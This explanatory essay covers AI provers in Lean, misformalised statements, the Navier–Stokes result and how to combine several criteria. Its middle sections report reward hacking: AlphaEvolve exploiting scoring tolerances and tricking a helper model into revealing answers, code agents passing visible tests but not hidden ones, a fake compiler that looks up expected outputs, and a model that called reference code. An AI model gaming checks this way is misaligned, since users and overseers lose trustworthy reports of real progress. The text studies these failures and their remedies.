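Mathematicians who state it this way take the natural numbers to start at 1, but in Lean they start at 0, so 0³ + 5³ = 5³ is a counterexample. An AI system that translated the theorem word for word could therefore produce a certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 would fix the statement, but Lean gives no warning that they are missing.

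Lean's arithmetic has other surprises. Every operation must return a value, so dividing by zero gives 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers also gives 0. As a result, "if a − b = 0 then a = b" is false for natural numbers in Lean.

### Misformalisation

A misformalisation is a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one. *Formal Conjectures* sorts these errors into three levels, based on the quality of the original text.

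At the translation level, the original problem is accurate and explicit, but the person or program writing the Lean version gets it wrong. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that asked solvers to prove an inequality and identify when its two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the question about equality.

At the underspecified level, the original statement is accurate but leaves readers to fill something in, as with the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem. At the source level, the original statement is wrong. For example, one benchmark problem gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables swapped. Its first case gives x = 2 and y = 5, which make the two sides 28 and 40.

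The *Formal Conjectures* collection has 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved problems, and the rest are mostly small tests of the definitions. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 misformalisations. The two most common types, which the project calls misrepresentation (48%) and semantic errors (35%), both belong to the translation level, where the source text was already accurate and explicit.

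Machines help find these errors by trying to prove and disprove the statements. If a statement is accidentally trivial, or its assumptions contradict each other, they may find a proof quickly. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations, so a surprisingly easy solution to an open problem is a reason to check how the problem was formalised.

The method is less good at catching a statement that is wrong but still difficult. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The other seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, so a failed attempt to prove one would not raise suspicion.

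Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faults in five widely used benchmarks for AI provers. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, counting revised versions, which produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings about issues such as a possible division by zero. For 398 findings, the checks produced formal evidence that the statement was unprovable or that its assumptions could never hold. The same fault may appear several times in these totals because many versions overlap.

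One faulty problem concerned the shortest period of a repeating sequence. Its Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period, without excluding zero. Every sequence matches itself after a shift of zero, so the assumptions were contradictory and a prover could derive any conclusion from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that faults in benchmarks can raise or lower a prover's score.

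### When nobody has settled what the problem is

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, many only a sentence or two long. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini to work through 700 that a website of his problems listed as open. Experts graded 200 of the solutions and judged 13 (6.5%) meaningfully correct. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), five of the problems addressed received solutions that seemed new, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

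The word "meaningfully" excludes a lot, because a proof can be correct and still answer a reading of the problem that nobody intended. Erdős Problem 728, for example, asks how large a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Taken literally, the question is trivial, because setting b = n makes the two products identical and a + b − n equal to a, which can be arbitrarily large. The problem becomes interesting only with a further condition, such as keeping a and b some way below n.

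*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how AI systems solved the problem. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof obtained with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, an AI prover. The problem was vaguely worded on its website, and participants in the site's forum decided that the proof, which settled one version, was only a partial result. They agreed on what the problem ought to be, and by 6 January Barreto had used the same systems to prove that version. Lean's kernel could certify both proofs, but people had to decide which one answered the question, and they worked out the criterion only after seeing a proof that didn't satisfy them.

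AI provers can succeed without relying on vague wording. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, AI solved some without human help, and Lean or a similar program verified every solution.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, they are

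∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an external force such as gravity. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so a blow-up would show that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

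In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Under its official problem statement, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, a solver can prove any one of four alternatives.

| Alternative | Space | External force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
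| C | Infinite | Any suitable smooth force | For some smooth start and force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any suitable smooth force | The same |

Alternatives A and C could both be true, if fluids stay smooth when left alone but some force can make them blow up.

OpenAI proved C and D in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company assigned separate groups of AI agents to the smooth and blow-up alternatives. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and formalizing it in Lean took another 17 hours. For every viscosity, the proof constructs a smooth force that acts on a fluid initially at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up. At time 1, the fluid's velocity becomes unbounded while its total energy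 stays finite.

OpenAI used the formal version of the problem in the *Formal Conjectures* collection instead of writing its own, changing only notation and other technical details. This is good practice, because a prover that also writes the statement could, deliberately or not, choose one that suits its proof. Provers have confirmed other major results against statements in the same collection, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials.

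Some mathematicians nevertheless think that OpenAI solved the wrong problem. Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Silvestre considers the Clay problem settled "but the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". Most experts had been thinking about a fluid without an external force, because they wanted to know whether the fluid's own motion could make it blow up. Alternative C lets the solver design an external force, and the one OpenAI used is very specific.

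Within ten days, three mathematicians had proved that flows sharing certain key properties with OpenAI's cannot blow up if the force is analytic in space. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) gives the proof. Being analytic is a stricter condition than being smooth. An analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere, so unlike some smooth functions, it cannot be zero in one region and gently rise from zero in another. A force of zero is analytic, so a flow of this type cannot blow up without a force, though some other type of flow still might.

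The first defence is that the official wording expressly allows a force. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method of building a force to cause a blow-up, also points out that every known fluid is subject to some external force. OpenAI adds that it did not put in an infinite force by hand. The force stays smooth while the velocity grows without limit, because the very large terms in the equations almost cancel.

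*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) partly answers the charge that the force is contrived. It proves that, for a fluid starting at rest, there is a force that causes a blow-up arbitrarily close to any smooth force. But this holds only for measures of closeness that give little weight to fine detail, and it doesn't make such forces likely in nature. Similarly, fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number, but a number picked at random from a continuous range is almost never a fraction.

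Both sides agree on what OpenAI proved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The critics object to using alternative C as a stand-in for what most specialists wanted to know. An expert wrote alternative C carefully, and it was public for 26 years, but its difference from the intended goal mattered much less while nobody could satisfy it. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed the difference, because even a faithful translation of alternative C includes the force.

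### The written proof and the Lean proof

OpenAI published a 166-page written proof alongside the Lean version. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that Lean has not checked the written proof.

The term "autoformalisation" is used for two different tasks. In the easier one, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and an AI system looks for any proof that Lean will accept, using the written proof as a guide. In the harder one, the system must translate the whole text faithfully, including each step of the argument. Success at the easier task doesn't show that the written proof is sound.

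To demonstrate this, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to turn the argument into Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. This helps someone who wants the theorem but misleads anyone checking whether the original proof was right.

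Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step solves an equation whose input is a function F and whose solution is written N⁻¹F. The written proof bounds the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of F:

‖N⁻¹F‖_m ≤ C_m ‖F‖_(m+4).

The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives. The part of the Lean proof that rules out a second, smooth solution with the same force uses a different argument to reach a different bound on the effect of pressure.

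The extra derivative is probably harmless, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem with the weaker bound. But Bastounis and colleagues argue that a reader who wants to use the written version of that bound can't cite Lean as evidence for it. They grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof contains an error.

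People can also establish that evidence by writing proofs out for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completes a two-part account of OpenAI's argument, written for this purpose. For Erdős Problem 728, Sothanaphan started from the Lean proof, wrote a readable version with a lot of help from ChatGPT, and checked it by hand. A table matches each of its 14 lemmas (intermediate results) to the Lean code. Readable versions also matter to people who want to learn from a proof, since a correct proof may offer little insight.

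### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case, and that this task is harder than the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

Suppose a textbook numbers all the polynomials that have k + 1 variables and whole-number coefficients, and calls the one numbered e "p_e". It defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which

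p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

The remark is school algebra if r_e exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so r_e refers to nothing. In that case, according to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark. The translator therefore has to decide whether there is an n such that p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) ≠ 0 for all x₁, …, x_k.

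For a single n, a program can try every combination of x's in turn and will stop only if it finds a solution, so whether there is no solution is a halting question. A device that answered every halting question correctly could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find a suitable n if there were one. If there weren't, the testing would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more x's, no method can settle every case, even with the device. By adding further layers of "there is" and "for all" to the definition, they construct an endless series of harder problems.

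Running Lean on the translation doesn't solve this. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so n_e doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n_e to 0 and r_e to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

The theorem is less discouraging in practice because it concerns only a translator that must, for every possible text, either translate it or declare it untranslatable. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no method works for all programs. Likewise, a mathematician who defines a number as the smallest of its kind normally proves that one exists. The theorem does not rule out a translator that can ask the author for this proof when the text omits it. It is also no reason to prefer human translators, since people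 have no known method for deciding all these cases either.

Most of the errors people have found are more ordinary. The *Formal Conjectures* figures point to mistakes in translating clear text, which a careful reader can catch. An AI reader is less certain to catch them. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious errors, and one reported that no statement in the book he examined was accurate.

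Zhang and colleagues' LeanMarathon had a narrower task and did better. People specify the target theorems, and a separate AI reviewer compares each one with its Lean version before proving starts. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, along with the lemmas they needed.

A person who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can let the kernel check the proof and read only the statement and any definitions it uses, which are usually a tiny fraction of the whole. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but a reader can quickly see whether the statement allows a or b to be zero.

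## Why a stated criterion leaves something out, and what search does with the gap

Unlike the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, most criteria have no written original to check them against. People state the part of their goal that they can, and a search optimizes only that part.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this problem in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once people target the measure itself. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. Once a university tries to lower its acceptance rate, the rate is no longer a good measure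 of how selective it is.

In AI, scoring well on a criterion without achieving the intended goal is usually called reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. An evolutionary search can do this without any intent, because it keeps whatever scores well. Often the score and the true quality rise together at first, and then the quality collapses while the score keeps rising. This can also happen when the evaluator is a trained model. Good results early in a run are therefore weak evidence that the criterion is sound.

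### Wrong, incomplete and badly implemented criteria

A criterion is wrong if it rewards something other than what people want. It is incomplete if it rewards the right thing but omits a requirement. It is badly implemented if the designer's description is right but the code computes something else. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers who ran evolutionary searches, including examples of all three.

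In one experiment, a researcher wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. The score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall, motionless towers, because the score rewarded height whether or not the creature jumped. The researcher then changed the score to the height reached by whichever part of the body had started out lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which scored very well by toppling over and kicking the foot of the pole into the air instead of jumping.

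A system called GenProg was supposed to repair a program that sometimes sorted lists incorrectly. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, but not that the output contained the numbers from the input. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Skalse and colleagues mention a hardware example of a similar omission, in which an evolved circuit that was meant to generate its own oscillating signal instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

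The badly implemented criterion was in a simulation of brakes for aircraft landing on a short runway. The designers wanted to stop the aircraft with as little force as possible. Some evolved solutions applied a force too large for the memory allotted to it, so the value overflowed and registered as zero. These solutions got a perfect score even though they would have destroyed the aircraft.

AlphaEvolve exploited similar gaps. In *math discovery at scale* (2025), a blog post about the 67 mathematical problems, Tao calls it extremely good at finding exploits in the scoring code. One problem asked for a convex polygon in which every corner is exactly equidistant from four others. The first version of the code accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the code could not distinguish their distances.

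This was an implementation error. The team had asked for equal distances, but the code checked for nearly equal ones. Georgiev and colleagues fixed it by scaling each polygon to a width of 1 and dividing its error by the square of its shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner had four.

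The team took a similar precaution with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's movement as a series of positions, and a sofa checked only at those positions could pass through a wall between them. The scoring code therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, this gave a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. The strict score undercounts, and the team estimates the true volume at 1.84.

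For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a program that could tile a grid of any size, but the team scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. One program was optimal on all of those grids but gave inconsistent results on other sizes. The obvious fix is to score every size, which the team left for a later experiment.

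It's harder to find a plainly wrong criterion among these problems, probably because a mathematical problem usually names the quantity to maximize. A guessing game comes closest. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The team wanted programs that reasoned from the answers, but the score rewarded a correct guess however the program obtained it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reveal the formula, and the best programs were soon competing to trick it as quickly as possible. Limiting the model to "yes" or "no" stopped the leak, but the cheap model was often wrong, so the score became noisier.

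Fixing each of the three kinds of fault takes different knowledge. A programmer can repair a bad implementation without learning anything new about what people want. To fix an incomplete criterion, someone has to notice what is missing, which often happens only when a result lacks it. Fixing a wrong criterion means choosing something else to measure, and the second choice may also be wrong, as happened with the jumping creatures.

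### When a proxy can't be hacked

Designers could avoid these surprises if they could prove in advance that a proxy was safe. Skalse and colleagues investigate when such a proof is possible. They call a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, for which

J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) but J_true(A) < J_true(B),

where J is the total reward that a system can expect. If no such pair exists, a system that gains on the proxy can never lose on the true goal, whatever route the search takes.

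In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can create ties but never reverses the owner's preference. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

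Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy can count them as equal, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, a proxy that only counts rooms wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen.

If the robot can clean a room on some days and not on others, rather than always or never, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen fails. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else scores 0.5 on the proxy and provides a true value of 0.5 per day. If it instead cleans the attic on four days in ten and the kitchen every day, it scores only 0.4 but provides 1.4.

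Skalse and colleagues' first theorem shows that this failure is general. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. If the system can adjust the probabilities of its actions continuously, an unhackable proxy must either rank every way of behaving exactly as the true goal does or be useless because it gives them all the same score. Considering only behaviour that scores close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help.

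A second theorem is more encouraging. For any finite set of behaviors that aren't all effectively the same, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. This seems closer to evolutionary search, which evaluates a finite number of candidates. But the theorem only shows that such a proxy exists. A designer normally has to choose a proxy before seeing the candidates, and has no general way to tell whether it is safe for them.

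Skalse and colleagues largely accept the objection that the definition is too strict because it counts disagreements that a search would never encounter. A robot that is learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward for doing so would be low. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem shows that there is almost always some room for a proxy to mislead, but not how often a search will find it or how much harm will result.

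### Omitting something that competes for resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identify conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. They assume that people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The proxy includes only some of these attributes, and a machine maximizes it.

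They prove that the true value then falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. The first is that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when increasing each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it takes. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designer includes and however the machine optimizes them.

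Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is the sum A + B + C + D, and limited attention and screen space impose the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. Suppose that A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, and none of them can go below zero. The true value is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the system moves resources to A and B, the true value and the proxy both rise until all four attributes equal 5, when the true value is 20, the highest possible, and the proxy is 10. The proxy can still rise after that, to a maximum of about 14.1, when A and B are each about 7.07 and C and D are zero. The true value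 is then also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Stopping early would have helped here, but the designers would have needed to know when to stop. The proxy rises smoothly from 2 to 14.1, with nothing to mark 10 as the best point. The worst case is much worse than this example, because a machine that is allowed to waste resources could destroy a great deal of diversity in its first moments for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the only safe choice against such a machine is to switch it off before it does anything.

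If the machine doesn't waste resources, people can do better by revising the proxy as they go. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses up. In this example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so sensitivity is highest for the scarcest attributes. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is a good proxy. Once A and B rise above 5, people should switch to C + D.

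Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly revising the criterion guarantees improvement until utility is equally sensitive to the most important attributes, as long as the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. However, people must know how much every attribute currently matters, including well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't measure it. People don't need an exact score for well-being, but they need to notice when it has become scarce.

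Revising a proxy can also work under a looser standard than Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers a definition under which a proxy is hackable only if optimizing it leads to worse true results than some reference policy. It proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable in this sense. Such a proxy can still rank many pairs of options wrongly.

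### Evolution toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study how fast a population evolves when its evaluator has the wrong target. In their model, every individual chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states. With probability *p*, only those who chose *a* have offspring, and otherwise only those who chose *b* do. A lineage whose members all choose *a* will therefore die out sooner or later. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which the share choosing *a*, called *f*, equals *p*. Any other lineage loses some growth in an average generation, and Lo and Zhao call this loss its regret:

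R = p · ln(p/f) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In their simulation, *p* has just changed from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new best behaviour, *f* = 0.6, and keeps it. The rest belong to a lineage that starts at *f* = 0.4 and can improve itself. In each generation, this second lineage creates one variant, which covers a random fraction of the distance to the evaluator's target, up to a half. Learning then covers a tenth of the remaining distance.

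Suppose the evaluator has the wrong target, 0.5 instead of 0.6. Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5 covers this case. It assumes that the target never changes and that both search and learning move toward it, while births still depend on the real environment.

By the evaluator's measure, everything goes well. The lineage closes in on 0.5 at a rate of about 0.82 per generation, which means that its regret relative to that target typically falls by about 56% each time. After around six generations, 99% of it has gone. But the true regret approaches

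0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

and stays there. More variants per generation would raise the rate, to a limit of about 1.6, without reducing the 0.020 at all.

The population eventually recovers because the small lineage with the right behaviour has more offspring in the long run. The population's regret then falls at twice the remaining regret of the misguided lineage, or about 0.04 per generation, which is roughly a twentieth of the speed at which that lineage approached the wrong target. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the better lineage would need about 450 generations to reach half the population.

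The flawed evaluator did some good, lowering the self-improving lineage's true regret from its starting value of 0.081. The outcome depends on where the target is, as the same formulas show for two other target values.

| Evaluator's target | True regret at the start | True regret at the target | Rate of correction by real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.010 per generation |
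| 0.50 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 0.040 per generation |
| 0.30 | 0.081 | 0.192 | 0.384 per generation |

A target of 0.3 leaves the lineage worse off than no attempt at improvement would, but the error shows up quickly in real outcomes. Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the remaining regret to about a quarter, but correcting it takes about four times as long. Small errors in the evaluator therefore do little harm in each generation but take a long time to correct.

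This pattern depends partly on the simplicity of the model. Behaviour is a single number, so a slightly wrong target can only produce slightly wrong behaviour, and nothing like the empty list that counted as sorted can occur. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error is disastrous. The proxy is correct everywhere except at an intermediate step toward the goal, where it mistakenly gives a reward one-twentieth as large as the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get any more reward, so it collects more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever.

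Lo and Zhao's model also has a remedy built in, because the right behaviour exists from the start and real outcomes determine who has offspring. The model has no mutation, so selection can't spread the right behaviour if nobody starts with it. A coding agent's survival doesn't normally depend on whether its programs work in practice, unless someone measures that and acts on the result. Lo and Zhao point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent achieved a false perfect score. The evaluator in their model is biased but fixed, whereas *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats an evaluator that changes during the process as a further source of error.

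### Code agents and the tests they cannot see

Researchers can measure reward hacking directly by letting a system improve its code on one set of tasks and then scoring the result on another. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, did this with three frontier models in five agent configurations. The agents repeatedly revised their code using scores from public tasks (the proxy), while the researchers held back a set of real tasks. Some tasks came from KernelBench, which involves speeding up small programs for graphics chips, and the rest came from ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems.

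In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the score improved on the public tasks but not on the real ones. This happened more often in longer searches, rising from 26.4% of cases after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study counts all of these as reward hacking. Some may be ordinary overfitting, in which a change happens to suit only the public tasks, but either way the user gets no real improvement.

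Stopping after 10 steps would have avoided more than half of these cases. But it would also have given up any real improvements from the other 90 steps, and about a quarter of the optimizations had already gone wrong by step 10. In another remedy, the agent stopped to criticize its own work, either at random points or after a suspicious jump in its score. This reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it had no consistent benefit, and in some settings it made things worse.

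More search doesn't reliably help in larger software projects either. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program for reading data files to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests checked separately that it could join two tables and group the results, and a hidden test required both in one query. The written specification required such combinations to work, so the hidden tests added no new requirements.

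Almost every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower, whichever of three search strategies it used. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. The gap was at most 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on some that needed more than 25,000. Project size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so other features of the tasks matter too.

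Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that builds two features separately and fails to connect them may simply have made a mistake. At the other extreme, one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that didn't compile anything, but recognized the test programs and looked up the expected answers in a table. A developer who saw only the visible score couldn't tell these two cases from each other or from a working system.

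A common defence is a hard correctness gate, which gives a candidate nothing if it fails a particular check, however well it does otherwise. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics chips. Smaller models often earned rewards by calling the existing reference program instead of writing a new one. A more capable model sometimes rewrote only the easy parts and left the slow, important part to the standard library. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's functions for these operations. Such a gate blocks only the shortcuts that someone has thought to forbid, and a gate that is too strict also rejects legitimate solutions.

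Held-out tests can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to predict it, but only if they cover something the visible tests miss. They also stop being independent if people use them to select programs. A team that runs 100 searches and releases the program with the best held-out score has made those tests part of the criterion, and needs a third set to measure how good the program is.

Using different scores at different levels of a system may help prevent reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents optimize one score while they work, and an outer loop selects among the agents by another. The researchers tested successive agents on 38 held-out combinations of programs and training contexts, of a type not used in selection, and found that later agents hacked rewards less than earlier ones. This is only one lineage, but it shows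 that selecting by an imperfect score doesn't necessarily make a self-improving system more likely to exploit that score.

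## Combining several criteria into one ranking

When a search exploits a missing requirement, the obvious fix is to add that requirement to the criterion. A more complete list of requirements still isn't enough for an evolutionary system to choose which variants to keep, because a variant that does better on one requirement often does worse on another.

Suppose a team is evolving a program that labels photographs. Design A is right 95% of the time and takes 120 milliseconds per photograph. Design B is right 93% of the time and takes 60 milliseconds. The team wants both accuracy and speed, but that isn't enough to determine which design the system should keep.

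### Weights, limits and fronts

The simplest solution is a weighted sum. Here, the score could be the accuracy minus a penalty *w* for every millisecond of delay (the latency):

S = accuracy − w × latency.

| Weight per ms | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.95 − 0.024 = 0.926 | 0.93 − 0.012 = 0.918 | A |
| 0.0005 | 0.95 − 0.060 = 0.890 | 0.93 − 0.030 = 0.900 | B |

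The measurements are the same in both rows. B is 60 ms faster than A but two percentage points less accurate, so the winner changes at *w* = 0.02/60, or about 0.00033. Whoever sets the weight decides how much accuracy a millisecond is worth, and measuring A and B more carefully won't determine that value.

Google Cloud recommends that AlphaEvolve users start with a weighted sum, after rescaling the metrics to comparable ranges. It advises against ratios such as accuracy divided by latency, because they are numerically unstable. A ratio like this also fixes the trade-off, since halving latency counts as much as doubling accuracy. Under this ratio, a program that took 59 ms and was right only 48% of the time would beat A.

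Another option is a hard constraint, in which the team sets a limit on one metric and optimizes the other. B wins if the limit is 100 ms and A wins if it is 150 ms, so the result depends on the team's judgement in setting the limit, as it did in setting the weight. Constraints suit requirements that nothing else should outweigh, such as correctness. They are cruder for latency. With a 100 ms limit, a program that takes 101 ms fails, and one that takes 60 ms gets no more credit than one that takes 99 ms.

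The team can also postpone the decision by keeping the whole Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose design C is 92% accurate and takes 90 ms. B is better on both criteria, so C is not on the front. Design D, with 94% accuracy and 100 ms, is on the front because A is slower and B is less accurate.

No value of *w* in the formula above selects D. A scores higher than D whenever *w* is below 0.0005, and B scores higher than D whenever *w* is above 0.00025, so at least one of them always beats it. A limit of 110 ms would select D. A weighted sum can therefore miss a reasonable compromise. Google Cloud suggests running the search at several constraint levels to trace the front.

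AlphaEvolve can also use the Pareto front during the search. If the evaluator returns several named scores, the system keeps the best program for each metric and draws parents from across the metrics, so it can use both a slow, accurate program and a faster, less accurate one to generate new programs.

Google Cloud advises using no more than three to five metrics, because with too many, almost every program is the best compromise of some kind and the search loses direction. If 100 candidates had random, unrelated scores, an average of about 5 would be on the Pareto front with two metrics, about 44 with five, and more than 90 with ten, at which point selecting by the front would eliminate very few candidates.

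Even with a short front, the team still has to choose between A, B and D. But choosing between three working programs may be easier than deciding in advance how much weight to give a millisecond.

### Sharing criteria without sharing a choice

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists face this problem when they choose between theories. He listed five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists broadly agree on these, but each is imprecise, and they often conflict.

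For example, Copernicus's system, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall. Copernicus's system was simpler in one sense, since it needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, while Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in either system.

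Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that scientists can fix an imprecise criterion, such as simplicity in astronomy, by splitting it. "Fewer circles" and "less calculation" are both clear, but someone then has to weigh one against the other. For Kuhn, many ways of weighing the criteria are acceptable, and there is no neutral way to choose among them. He concluded that two scientists with the same evidence can rationally make different choices.

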